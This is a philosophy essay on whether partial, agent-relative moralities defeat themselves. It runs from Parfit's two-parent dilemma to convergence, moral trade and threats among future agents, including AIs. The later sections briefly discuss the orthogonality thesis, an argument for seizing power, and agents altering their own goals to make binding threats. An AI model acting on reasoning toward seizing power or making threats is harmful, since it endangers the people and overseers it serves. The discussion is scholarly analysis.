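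A morality that gives the parents these aims is what Parfit calls *directly collectively self-defeating*. This means it is certain that if everyone in a group successfully follows the theory, each of them will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if none of them had. People follow a theory successfully if they do whichever of their possible acts best achieves those aims. The defeat is collective because each parent does the best they can for their own child, and their aim is achieved less well only because of the other's choice. It is direct because it results from what the parents do, not from failed attempts or the side effects of having a certain character.

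The example has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners in crime, held in separate rooms, must each decide whether to confess. In Parfit's version, both get ten years if both confess and two years if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets twelve years. Confessing saves each prisoner two years whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners will both confess and serve ten years instead of two.

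Maria may also care about Nina. If she gives Nina's benefits a weight of *w* relative to Leo's, teaching Leo is worth 2 to her and teaching Nina is worth 3*w*. She will teach Leo only if *w* is below 2/3. If both parents use a weight above 2/3, each will teach the other's child and there is no dilemma.

More generally, if a parent can give *a* units to their own child or a larger number, *b*, to the other parent's child, the dilemma arises only if *w* is below *a*/*b*. If parents count other children's interests at nine tenths of their own child's, they face the dilemma only when mutual help would raise each child's benefit by less than about 11 per cent. Parents therefore miss large gains only if they are strongly partial.

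Parfit thinks that two people seldom face a true dilemma, because they can usually influence each other's later choices, but that dilemmas involving many people are very common. For example, a parent who gives nothing towards clean air or conserving a scarce resource can spend what she saves on her own children, but if all parents do this, all their children may be worse off. Governments that put their own citizens first can harm the citizens of every country in the same way.

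### Why common aims cannot defeat themselves

Suppose instead that Maria and David both want the two children to get as much total benefit as possible. Teaching the other's child adds 3 units to the total, and teaching one's own adds only 2. So each will teach the other's child, and the total will be 6, the most they could achieve.

Parfit shows that the same holds for any theory that gives everyone common aims. If a group has produced the best outcome by a standard they all share, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so each has done what the theory requires. Disobeying the theory therefore can't be necessary for the group to get the best outcome. The argument doesn't work for partial parents, because no outcome is best by both parents' standards. Maria would most like Leo to get 5 units, which would leave Nina with nothing.

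Common aims do not guarantee the best outcome. Suppose two engineers each choose one of three settings for a pump that supplies a village. The pump delivers 6 litres a second if both choose setting 1, 8 if both choose setting 2, and 10 if one chooses setting 2 and the other setting 3. Any other combination jams it. If both choose setting 1, neither can increase the flow by changing alone, so both have followed the theory that they should deliver as much water as possible. If both choose setting 2, neither has followed the theory, since either could have increased the flow by switching alone to setting 3. Yet the village gets more water than when both follow it by choosing setting 1.

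Parfit does not count this as self-defeat, because the engineers would also have followed the theory if they had produced 10 litres. The theory fails to lead them to the best outcome, but it does not lead them away from it. He thinks people can partly solve the problem by considering the effects of what they do together as well as those of each person's act.

### Why self-defeat might matter more for a morality

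Self-interest is collectively self-defeating too, as the prisoners show, but Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory that it is rational to pursue one's own interests. Each prisoner does better for himself by confessing than by staying silent. The other's confession harms him, but the theory doesn't imply that other people's pursuit of self-interest will be good for him. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) compares the self-interest theorist to a coach in a competitive sport, who doesn't claim that her advice will work better if the opponents also follow it.

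According to Parfit, a theory of individual rationality can accept that its aims are worse achieved when everyone follows it, but a morality can't, because a morality answers the question of how we should *all* act. Even egoists choosing what to teach in every school would choose some form of morality over egoism. A Kantian asks what she could rationally will that everyone do, and Maria could not will that all parents favour their own children in a case where this leaves Leo with less. Philosophers who think morality consists of the rules that members of a society would rationally agree on should also reject a rule that is worse for every member by that member's own standards.

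Maria might reply that although it is unfortunate that both children get less, she and David still acted rightly. Parfit answers that she is assuming the morality in question. She could defend it by claiming that only avoiding wrongdoing matters, not whether the children benefit. But then parents' duties would be like rules whose only purpose is to test our obedience, and hardly anyone thinks of them that way.

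She might also object that Parfit is assuming consequentialism, since he complains about bad results. Parfit replies that Maria and David have each achieved their own aim less well, and that he isn't asking for the highest total of everyone's results. A believer in special obligations can regret this for each of them without believing in any neutral value.

A parent may also care about being the one who helps. If Maria wants Leo to learn mathematics *from her*, David can't achieve this aim for her, but Parfit points out that he may be able to make it easier. Suppose each parent can either gain two free hours to spend with their own child or do an errand that gives the other parent three. The dilemma is then the same, even though each parent now wants to be the one who helps.

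### What the revision requires

Parfit proposes that whenever our morality would be self-defeating, we should all ideally do what will make each person's moral aims better achieved. Maria and David, for example, should teach each other's children. This applies if everyone will comply. Usually some people won't, so he adds a rule for those cases.

His example is poor fishermen who are exhausting their fish stocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, ten families fish in the same lake. If a family limits its catch, its own children lose 4 units of food, but the larger stock gives every family's children, including its own, 1 unit. Any family that limits its catch leaves its own children 3 units worse off, whatever the others do. If all ten limit their catch, each family's children gain 10 units and lose 4, so they are 6 units better off than if nobody had.

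If only some families limit their catch, their children gain 1 unit for each family that does and lose 4. With four families they break even, and with five they are 1 unit better off than if nobody had joined. Parfit uses *k* for the smallest number of contributors that leaves their children better off, so here *k* is 5. He claims that each person ought to contribute if he believes that there will be at least *k* contributors. If a fisherman expects fewer, the rule doesn't require him to join a scheme that would leave his children no better off than if nobody had joined.

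Above the threshold, joining is still worse for a fisherman's own children, so love for them does not give him a sufficient motive, and he needs a moral reason. Parfit suggests that if he stays out, his children will be free riders. When five families limit their catch, the children of the other five families gain 5 units each, while the contributors' children gain only 1.

With two parents, *k* is 2, which shows a weakness in the rule. If Maria and David each expect the other not to cooperate, neither has to, and both children get 2 units although nobody has broken the rule. The rule also doesn't specify how confident David has to be that Maria will cooperate. One natural test is whether Nina can expect more than the 2 units she would get if neither parent cooperated. If David thinks there is a probability *q* that Maria will teach Nina, then Nina can expect 3*q* units if he teaches Leo,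 which exceeds 2 only if *q* is above 2/3.

The revision concerns how people should act, but Parfit does not think they should always be *disposed* to act in this way. He imagines two strangers who each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save one of their own, two children live, and if both save three of the other's, six live. Someone who loves her children may be unable to let one of them die to save three children she doesn't know. Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents have such love, even though four more children die in this case. He doesn't extend this excuse to governments, which he thinks should be able to stop putting their own citizens first when this would be better for all their citizens.

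### Does ordinary morality already contain the revision?

Several philosophers discussed the charge soon after the book appeared, among them Joseph Mendola in *Parfit on directly collectively self-defeating moral theories* (1986). The most damaging reply came from Arthur Kuflik in *A Defense of Common-Sense Morality* (1986). As Adams reports it, Kuflik argued that common-sense morality already includes what Parfit wanted to add. Ordinary people think that the fishermen ought to make a joint effort to limit their catch. They also think it unfair for one man to fish without restraint when enough of the others are holding back, even if he does it for his children. Parfit granted this point that year.

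Common-sense morality can also handle the case of the two parents if they can talk. The best thing Maria can do for Leo may be to promise to teach Nina, on condition that David promises to teach Leo. Both would then have to keep their promises. Parfit used this to argue for his revision, since it suggests that our own morality favours the cooperative outcome. But it equally supports Kuflik, because special obligations and the duty to keep promises lead to that outcome without any revision.

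Kuflik's reply is less convincing when the parents can't communicate. A fisherman who ignores the limit takes advantage of people who are keeping to it. Maria has no such scheme to take advantage of, and she has made no promise. I doubt most people would think she wronged anyone by spending the afternoon with her own son. In this case, Parfit's revision does seem to add a new requirement, but only if she believes David will cooperate.

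If Kuflik is right about most cases, the charge shows only that a sensible morality containing agent-relative reasons must also contain duties of fairness that sometimes override them, not that there are no such reasons. Maria would still have special reason to help Leo, and this reason would explain why she gains from an arrangement with David.

### Must a morality succeed collectively?

Adams also doubts that self-defeat would show that common-sense morality is mistaken, partly because of a worry about the idea that a morality gives people aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this idea controversial because some moral principles seem to restrict how people may pursue their aims.

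Suppose a doctor can give the patient in front of her the best treatment, or give him something cheaper and save the money for equipment that would help her later patients more. If her aim is to do as much as possible for her patients over her whole career, she should save the money. But she may think her duty is simply to do her best for the patient she is treating. If the stakes for him are high enough, many non-consequentialists would say that she should give him the best treatment and accept that she will do less for her patients overall. Adams asks why such people should think their morality has failed when it doesn't produce the best results, even judged by their own concerns.

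This is a good answer for many professional duties and for constraints such as the prohibition on lying, but it is weaker in Maria's case. She wants to do right by Leo, but she also wants him to do well, and a morality that made her indifferent to that would misdescribe what parents owe their children.

Adams also worries about Parfit's appeal to universal compliance. Parfit compares the results of everyone perfectly following our morality with the results of everyone perfectly following a revised one. Neither will ever happen, so it is unclear why the comparison should decide which morality is correct. Adams thinks it would be a more serious criticism if *teaching* common-sense morality to real people, who would often disobey it, led to worse results by its own standards than teaching something else. That is a claim about psychology and education, which the tables for the two parents can't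 establish.

For a moral realist, the crucial question is whether a morality could be true even if its aims are worse achieved when everyone follows it. Parfit thinks that consequentialism might be true even if it would be better for people not to believe it, because a theory's truth does not depend on the effects of believing it. A realist like Ross could say something similar about special obligations. If it is a fact that parents have special reason to help their own children, it may also be a fact that parents who act on this reason sometimes make it harder for one another to help their children.

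The two claims aren't quite parallel, because consequentialism would cause trouble through people's beliefs and characters, while special obligations cause it when people do exactly what they should. Parfit could also say that morality is by nature something for people to live by together. Adams accepts a version of this idea. He thinks that calling an act wrong partly means that people should in general publicly discourage it, and he sees no conflict between this and objective moral truth. So a realist may adopt Parfit's requirement, but she needs some reason beyond her realism. Without one, the two-parent case gives her evidence that special obligations have limits, but doesn't prove that there are none.

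### Self-defeating constraints

Duties unrelated to family can have the same structure. In *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better*, Semrau and Forcehimes claim that a moral theory is unacceptable if there could be a situation in which everyone would have more reason to prefer the results of everyone acting wrongly to the results of everyone acting rightly. They argue against *agent-relative consequentialism*, a kind of theory proposed by Sen and Portmore that ranks outcomes differently for different agents.

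*Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) gives an example in which Charlie and Debbie each have a powerful desire to kill, and without treatment each will kill three children. Each has one dose of a drug. Each can take the dose and kill one child fewer, or give it to the other, who will then kill two fewer. Each has the special aim of not killing, so each should take their own dose, and each will then kill two children. If they had exchanged doses, each would have killed only one.

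Hammerton replies that this is Parfit's problem restated, that it therefore affects agent-relative theories in general, and that Parfit's solution still works. A consequentialist can't just add a rule about cooperation, because his theory's only duty is to bring about the best outcome, so Hammerton changes the ranking of outcomes. In cases of this kind, the outcome in which everyone cooperates ranks higher relative to each agent than any in which not everyone does. If some people won't cooperate, the best outcomes relative to you are those in which you are one of at least *k* people who do.

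A critic could call these additions *ad hoc*, made only to save the theory from an objection. Hammerton answers that moral theories that try to fit ordinary judgements are already complicated, so another principle does little harm. He also takes up Parfit's claim that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts and ignore what people do together. If Parfit is right, the additions correct this mistake. Frank Jackson, whose defence of caring for one's nearest and dearest relied on expected value, has disputed that it is a mistake. Hammerton adds that if Kuflik and others are right that common-sense morality already avoids self-defeat, then a consequentialism built to match it will too.

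These replies seem to me to answer the charge that the new ranking is *ad hoc*, but the ranking has a problem in the two-parent case. It implies that, relative to Maria, it is better for Leo to get 3 units through cooperation than to get 5 because both she and David teach him. She may well think it would be unfair to take advantage of David, but it is odd to say that she should therefore *prefer* the outcome in which her son gets less. Parfit's version avoids this problem because it is about what the parents ought to do, so Maria can keep her preference and accept that it would be wrong to act on it.

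### Would parents who reason alike cooperate anyway?

The parents might not need a revised morality if each knows that the other thinks the same way. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made this argument about self-interested players in a 1983 column for *Scientific American*, later reprinted in his book *Metamagical Themas*. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect in a game with the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing.

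Hofstadter reasoned that if the game has a rational choice, all rational players will find it, so they will all make the same choice. Each would earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, so a player who sees this should cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrational*. Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

If Maria and David are superrational and know it, they can ignore the outcomes in which one child gets 5 units and the other gets none. Either both will teach their own child, and each child will get 2 units, or both will teach the other's child, and each will get 3. Each parent would therefore teach the other's child for the sake of their own. They would cooperate even though they shared no aim and no moral rule required it.

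The standard objection is that Maria's choice is evidence about what David will do but does not *cause* it. Either he will teach Leo or he won't, and in both cases Leo gets 2 more units if Maria teaches him. *Causal decision theorists* accept this reasoning because they think people should choose an act by what it would bring about. *Evidential decision theorists* think people should choose the act that gives them most reason to expect good results. If deciding to teach Nina would make Maria confident that David was teaching Leo, they would advise her to teach Nina.

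For an evidential theorist, the answer depends on how likely the parents are to choose alike. Suppose Maria cares only about Leo and thinks there is a probability *p* that David will choose as she does. If she teaches Nina, Leo can expect 3*p* units. If she teaches Leo, he can expect 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 3*p*. She should teach Nina if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If she gives Nina's benefits half as much weight as Leo's, the threshold falls to 62.5 per cent. A causal theorist would tell her to teach Leo in both cases, even if *p* were 100 per cent.

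The same dispute arises over a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You may take a closed box, or the closed box together with an open one that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that you would take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million. But the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking the closed one alone would. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people is a pair of such puzzles. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

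Parfit's definition of the dilemma fits the causal theory, since it requires only that neither person's choice would cause the other to make the same choice. By this definition, parents who reason alike still face the dilemma, and each could still have done more for their own child by choosing differently. If the evidential theory is correct, though, rational parents who are sufficiently alike would cooperate and avoid the bad result that Parfit describes.

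The case for cooperation is strongest between exact duplicates in exactly similar situations, because it is hard to imagine them choosing differently. Most people are much less alike, and even Hofstadter's friends didn't behave as if they mirrored each other. Superrationality also wouldn't help Maria if David were confident that she would cooperate whatever he did, or if his position were so different from hers that she could learn little about her own reasoning from his.

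### Where nobody can gain together

This solution works only if some outcome is better for each parent's child. Suppose that David has no useful skill, and that Maria can give 2 units to Leo or 8 to Nina. If she gives Nina's good less than 1/4 the weight of Leo's, she will teach Leo, although teaching Nina would do four times as much good. Her morality isn't self-defeating here, because the alternative is worse by her own standards, so Parfit's revision does not apply. The same is true when there is one dose of medicine for two sick children.

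Adams thinks this is where partial and impartial moralities disagree most deeply. Parfit had claimed that there are countless cases in which everyone's children, clients or compatriots would be better off if nobody gave them priority. Adams replies that this condition is very strong and probably fails in most cases where putting one's own people first is plausible. More often, impartiality would help some people's children at the expense of others'. And where everyone does gain from cooperation, no child has reason to feel betrayed by a parent who joins in.

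Parfit accepts that his argument does not support a simpler revision, on which each of us should always do what best achieves *everyone's* moral aims taken together. This revision would give us common aims, and on the whole people would achieve their moral aims better, but some would achieve theirs less well. If everyone always helped strangers in distress, for example, most people would benefit, but the rich, who have bodyguards and attendants, might not. A Kantian can ask the rich to choose rules as if they didn't know who they were. But Parfit's argument is for people who already accept common-sense morality, and he sees that he can't require this of them without assuming the impartiality he would be trying to prove.

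Parfit's revision may even unite some partial people against others. Suppose Leo and Nina are preparing for an entrance exam, and every mark they gain makes Omar's niece less likely to get a place. Maria and David still do better by teaching each other's children, so under the revision they should cooperate if each expects the other to. Omar's niece is then worse off than if they had each taught their own child, and the revision gives them no new reason to consider her interests.

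## Could future agents with different aims converge or compromise?

Parfit's revision helps partial people only when cooperation leaves each of them better off by their own standards. Some people hope that wiser agents won't need such a rule. They expect that beings far more intelligent than we are, or who have thought about ethics for thousands of years, will end up pursuing the same good. Maria's and David's descendants would then have no opposing aims to reconcile.

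### Intelligent agents with strange goals

Intelligence alone probably wouldn't make agents' aims converge. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any *final goal* (something an agent wants for its own sake). By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, an artificial agent could excel at all three and want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

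A very intelligent agent might not come to want what is good. David Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire, in which case discovering what is good wouldn't be enough to change what an agent wants. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, because an agent's existing desires might outweigh any motive that came from its moral beliefs, or it might never form those beliefs. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, which Bostrom allows, an agent could plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty for understanding them.

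The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent can have, not what agents morally ought to do, so it can't settle whether moral truth gives them shared aims. If utilitarianism is true, an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand ought to relieve pain instead. Even if the thesis were false, so that every highly intelligent agent did what morality required, their aims could still conflict if morality contained agent-relative reasons.

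### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this *WAM-convergence*, short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. Conditions are reasonably good if nothing, such as human extinction or an early irreversible decision, has already made a great future impossible.

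WAM-convergence requires people to want to do what is best *whatever that turns out to be*, which philosophers call wanting it *de dicto*. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, her motivation is to help the poor, not to do what is best *de dicto*.

The standard is this high because *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay in Forethought's series, argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve even half the value of the best one we could realistically hope for. A future society could lose most of that value through one mistake, such as a wrong view about the interests of digital minds or about how large a population should be. If the range is that narrow, people are unlikely to reach it by accident.

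Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that a world dictator would work out what was best and then do it, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a dictator probably would. People with very different outlooks do agree now about the value of health and wealth, but these are useful whatever one ultimately wants. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With more advanced technology, the first might create beings who feel constant bliss and want almost nothing, and the second might regard their lives as empty.

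Some agreement is a response to pressure. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. People have also reflected very little so far, and further reflection could move their views apart. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they walk, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

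Past moral progress isn't strong evidence either. Our values naturally look better to us than our ancestors' values do. Real progress has often happened because victims of injustice organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude might not complain.

The main argument against WAM-convergence is that it's unlikely to happen whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view will probably strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate those who hold them, people may avoid learning a truth that would move them to act against their interests, as some of us avoid conversations about how much we should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate, people may learn the truth and not act on it.

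If realism is false, it's hard to see why people would converge on exactly the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on *subjectivism*, the view that what is morally better for someone to believe in depends on that person's own preferences, perhaps after ideal reflection. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce the most pleasure from given resources. They would also have to choose how to reflect, for example how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory, and nothing in subjectivism would make them choose the same way.

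The argument about anti-realism is strong if its target is as narrow as the earlier essay claims. The argument about realism depends more on what the moral truth turns out to be, because utilitarianism would require most people to give up much of what they care about, but not every possible moral truth would.

### Accurate beliefs without a common goal

Suppose parents do have special reason to care for their own children, and everyone in some future society knows this and acts on it. Their convergence would be widespread and accurate, and their beliefs would motivate them. It still wouldn't be WAM-convergence, which requires people to be motivated to promote what is good *overall*. Maria would be motivated to save Leo even if it made no difference overall whether she saved him or Nina.

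This is an inference from the definition. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw it, though some of what they say comes close. *No Easy Eutopia* represents each moral view by a single ranking of possible futures. It points out that this doesn't limit the essay to consequentialist views, since a view can rank every future without always telling people to bring about the best one. That leaves room for special reasons, but neither this essay nor Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses what would happen if everyone acted on them. A footnote in *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who thinks the future is about as good as it can be if her own friends and family live well and nothing terrible happens elsewhere. But the footnote is about subjectivists, and doesn't consider whether the moral facts themselves could favour each person's own family.

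In the passage closest to Maria's case, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would do what their reflective selves recommended. They treat partiality as something that reflection might remove. But if we have special reasons to benefit our partners, accurate reflection would support buying the present.

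This also affects their argument about realism. They fear that people who learn the moral truth won't act on it because it is so far from what they already want. A truth that included special obligations would be closer to what most people want, so they might accept it more easily and act on it more reliably. But it would also make people's aims differ more.

*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay (2025). None of the readers who commented on the summary mentioned agent-relative reasons. One suggested that the few people who actively seek the good might gradually influence everyone else, and Moorhouse replied that mistaken ideas might spread more easily than true ones.

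Great wealth might make partial people's aims more alike without changing their beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maria has *M* units of resources, and that helping Leo matters less and less as his needs are met, while each unit she spends on strangers is worth as much as the last. If she spends *x* units on Leo, she wants to maximise

10 ln *x* + (*M* − *x*).

Once she has spent *x* units on Leo, the next unit is worth 10/*x* if she spends it on him and 1 if she spends it on strangers, so she should spend 10 units on Leo however many more she has. That is half of her resources if she has 20 units but only 1 per cent if she has 1,000, in which case she and David would have the same aim for the other 99 per cent.

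Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss a similar argument, that people who have satisfied their selfish desires will spend the rest of their wealth altruistically. They think it has some force, but probably not much, because some people may want something for themselves without limit, such as more galaxies or more copies of themselves. They estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, which is only 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. Care for one's own children is probably easier to satisfy than a desire for galaxies. But loyalty to one's own group might be impossible to satisfy if it gives people a reason to want as many members as possible.

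### Would reflection make aims more alike?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI and philosophy, is less confident about the nature of morality than most people who argue about it. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, he describes six possibilities and what each implies for intelligent beings in general.

| What there might be | What reflection would lead to |
| --- | --- |
| Facts about what everyone should value, which most advanced species discover | Most intelligent beings have similar preferences |
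| The same facts, but only part of each mind responds to them | Shared moral values alongside idiosyncratic ones |
| Only facts about how to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences | A correct result for each being, which may differ from one to the next |
| No facts of either kind, but each person's reflection settles down | Each person has values of their own |
| No facts of either kind, and reflection doesn't settle down | Someone's values might depend on whether they drank coffee first |
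| No normative facts at all, even about rationality | There isn't even one right way to pursue a goal |

Dai's table has no separate place for agent-relative moral facts. They don't fit in the second row, where beings share moral values and also have idiosyncratic ones, because those idiosyncratic values come from parts of the mind that don't respond to morality. Maria would still have special reason to help Leo if she had no such parts.

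So Maria and David belong in the first row, where "similar preferences" is ambiguous in the same way as Smith's talk of convergence. In the comments, Dai rewrote the first possibility to cover non-consequentialist views, saying that most intelligent beings would share similar *moralities*. Maria and David share a morality, and both go to the pharmacy because of it. Dai also clarified that he was writing about what people should value and was leaving out cooperation and compromise.

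In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how much people's values would differ after reflection. He starts from a fear he associates with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a powerful AI with values slightly different from ours would create a world we would consider almost worthless. Carlsmith asks why we shouldn't fear the same of other people. Human brains are similar, but people's values might still differ after long reflection, and with enough power even a small difference might matter enormously. Anyone who takes this fear seriously may then have to distrust nearly everyone else. Carlsmith is uneasy about this because it seems to give each person a reason to seize power.

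Agent-relative reasons would make the problem harder in one way, because making agents more similar wouldn't solve it. Two exact duplicates who each loved their own child would have identical characters and opposing aims. In another way they may make it easier, because these differences in aims need not lead to the worthless worlds that people fear from slightly different values. If Maria gives Nina's good a weight of 0.9, she would consider a world in which Nina flourished nearly as good as one in which Leo did.

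Moorhouse and MacAskill reply to the argument for seizing power. Suppose someone has a billionth of all power, almost nobody else will ever share her values, and the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If she spent her life increasing her power a hundredfold, she could raise this to about a millionth. But if many humans, aliens and AIs would converge on the truth, the future is already worth far more, and she could probably do more good by making it slightly more likely to go well. They conclude that she should act mainly on the assumption that convergence is possible.

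The reply requires only that more is at stake if convergence happens, even if convergence is unlikely. But it assumes that people who converged on the truth would pursue what she values. If the truth gave them special reason to favour their own groups, convergence would add less value to the future by her standards, weakening the argument.

### Moral trade

Even if convergence is unlikely, people with different aims may still be able to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a very good future. They imagine that only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, accept the correct view and want to use most of their resources to promote the good. This minority could achieve much of what it wants by trading with everyone else.

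The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of moral trade in his article *Moral Trade* (2015). People ordinarily trade because they have different tastes, needs or resources. People with different moral views can also make exchanges that each considers an improvement by their own moral outlook. Suppose Ruth thinks it is very wrong to eat meat, and Omar cares much more about poverty. If Ruth gives some of her income to poor families in return for Omar becoming a vegetarian, each gives up something that matters less to them morally than what they get. They have to trust each other, because Omar might eat meat in secret and Ruth might have been planning to donate anyway.

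Maria and David's agreement to teach each other's children is a similar exchange, although they hold the same moral view. This kind of trade requires only that the parties have different aims.

The gains can be large when the same resources serve two outlooks at once. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, and together they create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 50 units of resources, and each unit can produce 1 unit of bliss, 1 unit of wisdom, or 0.8 of each. Each group gets 50 units of what it values if they work separately, and 80 if they spend everything on the mixture. The mixture is better for both whenever a unit spent on it produces more than half as much of each good as a unit spent on that good alone.

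Even a small minority can gain a lot in this way. Suppose the bliss group has only 10 of the 100 units. If it spends all 10 on the mixture and persuades the wisdom group to spend 40 of its 90 units the same way, there will be 40 units of bliss instead of 10. The wisdom group will get 40 units of wisdom from the mixture and 50 from its other 50 units, the same 90 it would have had alone. If the bliss group asks it to put slightly less into the mixture, both groups gain.

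### When both sides want the same resources

Aims that seem very similar can be harder to combine than aims that differ. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no single act worships both gods. Two groups that each favour their own kind have the same problem as Annie and Bob. They want the same land and energy for the same sort of purpose, and what supports a member of one group usually doesn't support a member of the other.

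This is most serious when both groups value resources linearly. No exchange of identical units can then benefit both, as in the earlier division of 100 units. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could become more common as people get richer, because people who have satisfied their limited desires have only unlimited ones left to spend resources on.

But groups with linear values could still trade if they value different kinds of resources. Moorhouse suggests in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that people who want humanity to last might be able to trade with people who want something very different to replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10 units of resources near the Earth and 90 far away, and that each group starts with half of each. The friends of humanity value a nearby unit at 1 and a distant one at 0.1, while the other group values every unit at 1. The friends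 of humanity start with 9.5 units of value and the other group with 50. If the friends of humanity give up 20 distant units for the other group's 5 nearby ones, their total rises to 12.5 and the other group's rises to 65.

Groups that want exactly the same thing can also gain from an agreement if fighting over it would be harmful. Suppose Maria and David reach the pharmacy together and would have a 20 per cent chance of breaking the vial if they struggled for it. If they are equally strong, a struggle would give each child a 40 per cent chance of getting the dose. Drawing lots would give each child a 50 per cent chance, so both parents should prefer the draw, even though only one child can be saved.

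However, the stronger parent may not accept a fair draw. If Maria would win a struggle nine times out of ten, struggling gives Leo a 72 per cent chance and Nina an 8 per cent chance. An even draw would cut Leo's chance to 50 per cent. Maria and David would both do better by their children with a draw that gave Leo a 90 per cent chance and Nina a 10 per cent chance. If the parents think only of their own children's chances, they will bargain to an agreement that reflects how strong each of them is.

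### Threats

Bargaining between groups with opposing aims can also go badly wrong if one side, instead of offering a trade, threatens to make things worse by the other's standards unless it gets its way. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, the result will probably be worse by his standards than if Alice had never been there.

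Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help groups that want to trade but don't trust each other. Bostrom describes another way to make commitments, in which an agent that could change its own final goals, and let others verify the change, could make itself want to keep its side of a bargain or carry out a threat. Threats will be more effective if people can commit firmly to carrying them out.

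Even a few executed threats might destroy most of the value of the future. In Forethought's example, people devote 1 per cent of all resources to carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things matter only as much as good things, the future keeps 98 per cent of its value, because the 1 per cent spent on threats produces no good and does an equal amount of harm. If bad things matter a hundred times as much, 100 units of bad outweigh the 99 units of good, so the future is worse than nothing. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

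Partiality seems to make people easier to threaten. Someone who wants money from Maria can get more by threatening Leo than by threatening a child she has never met. If she cared equally about every child, threatening Leo would work no better than threatening any other. A group known to care intensely about its own kind has the same weakness.

The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed a defence against threats that he calls *surrogate goals*. An agent would start caring about something harmless as much as it cares about what others might threaten. If Maria could make herself dread the destruction of a pebble as much as she dreads harm to Leo, a blackmailer could threaten the pebble instead. She would still be open to blackmail, but if she refused to pay, he would only destroy a pebble. The defence depends on the blackmailer believing that her new concern is real. Human beings can't easily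 change what they care about, though artificial agents might find it easier.

### What partial agents may not do

People who know the whole moral truth may also know of constraints on how they may pursue their aims, which the parties so far have ignored. If it is wrong to harm an innocent child, Maria may not injure Nina to get the dose, or threaten to. In the central argument, every agent acts on all of his or her reasons. If the moral truth includes such constraints, these agents wouldn't threaten to torture each other's families or destroy each other's kind, and the most dangerous threats would have to come from people who didn't know the truth or didn't act on it.

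An agent-relative morality might not contain constraints. Egoism doesn't, and neither would a theory on which each group should do what is best for itself. But common-sense morality contains both special obligations and constraints, and people who believe in special obligations mostly believe in them because of their judgements about cases. Their judgement that Maria may not injure Nina is at least as firm as their judgement that she should put Leo first.

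Some believers in constraints think that people may break them to prevent a great enough disaster. A group that believed its survival was at stake might then argue that it could harm outsiders. The natural reply is that the group's special reasons to care about its own members don't count in deciding whether the disaster is great enough. If Maria may not kill one stranger to save another, it seems that she may not kill one to save Leo either. Breaking a constraint would be justified, if ever, only to prevent a loss that was bad enough from everyone's point of view, and agents with different aims could agree about which losses those are.

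Constraints leave many conflicts unresolved, though. They don't determine how two groups should divide a galaxy that belongs to neither, and they allow people to withhold help. Maria can refuse to teach Nina unless David teaches Leo, which is an ordinary bargain as long as she doesn't already owe Nina the lesson. The same reasoning would allow a rich group to drive a very hard bargain with a poor one.

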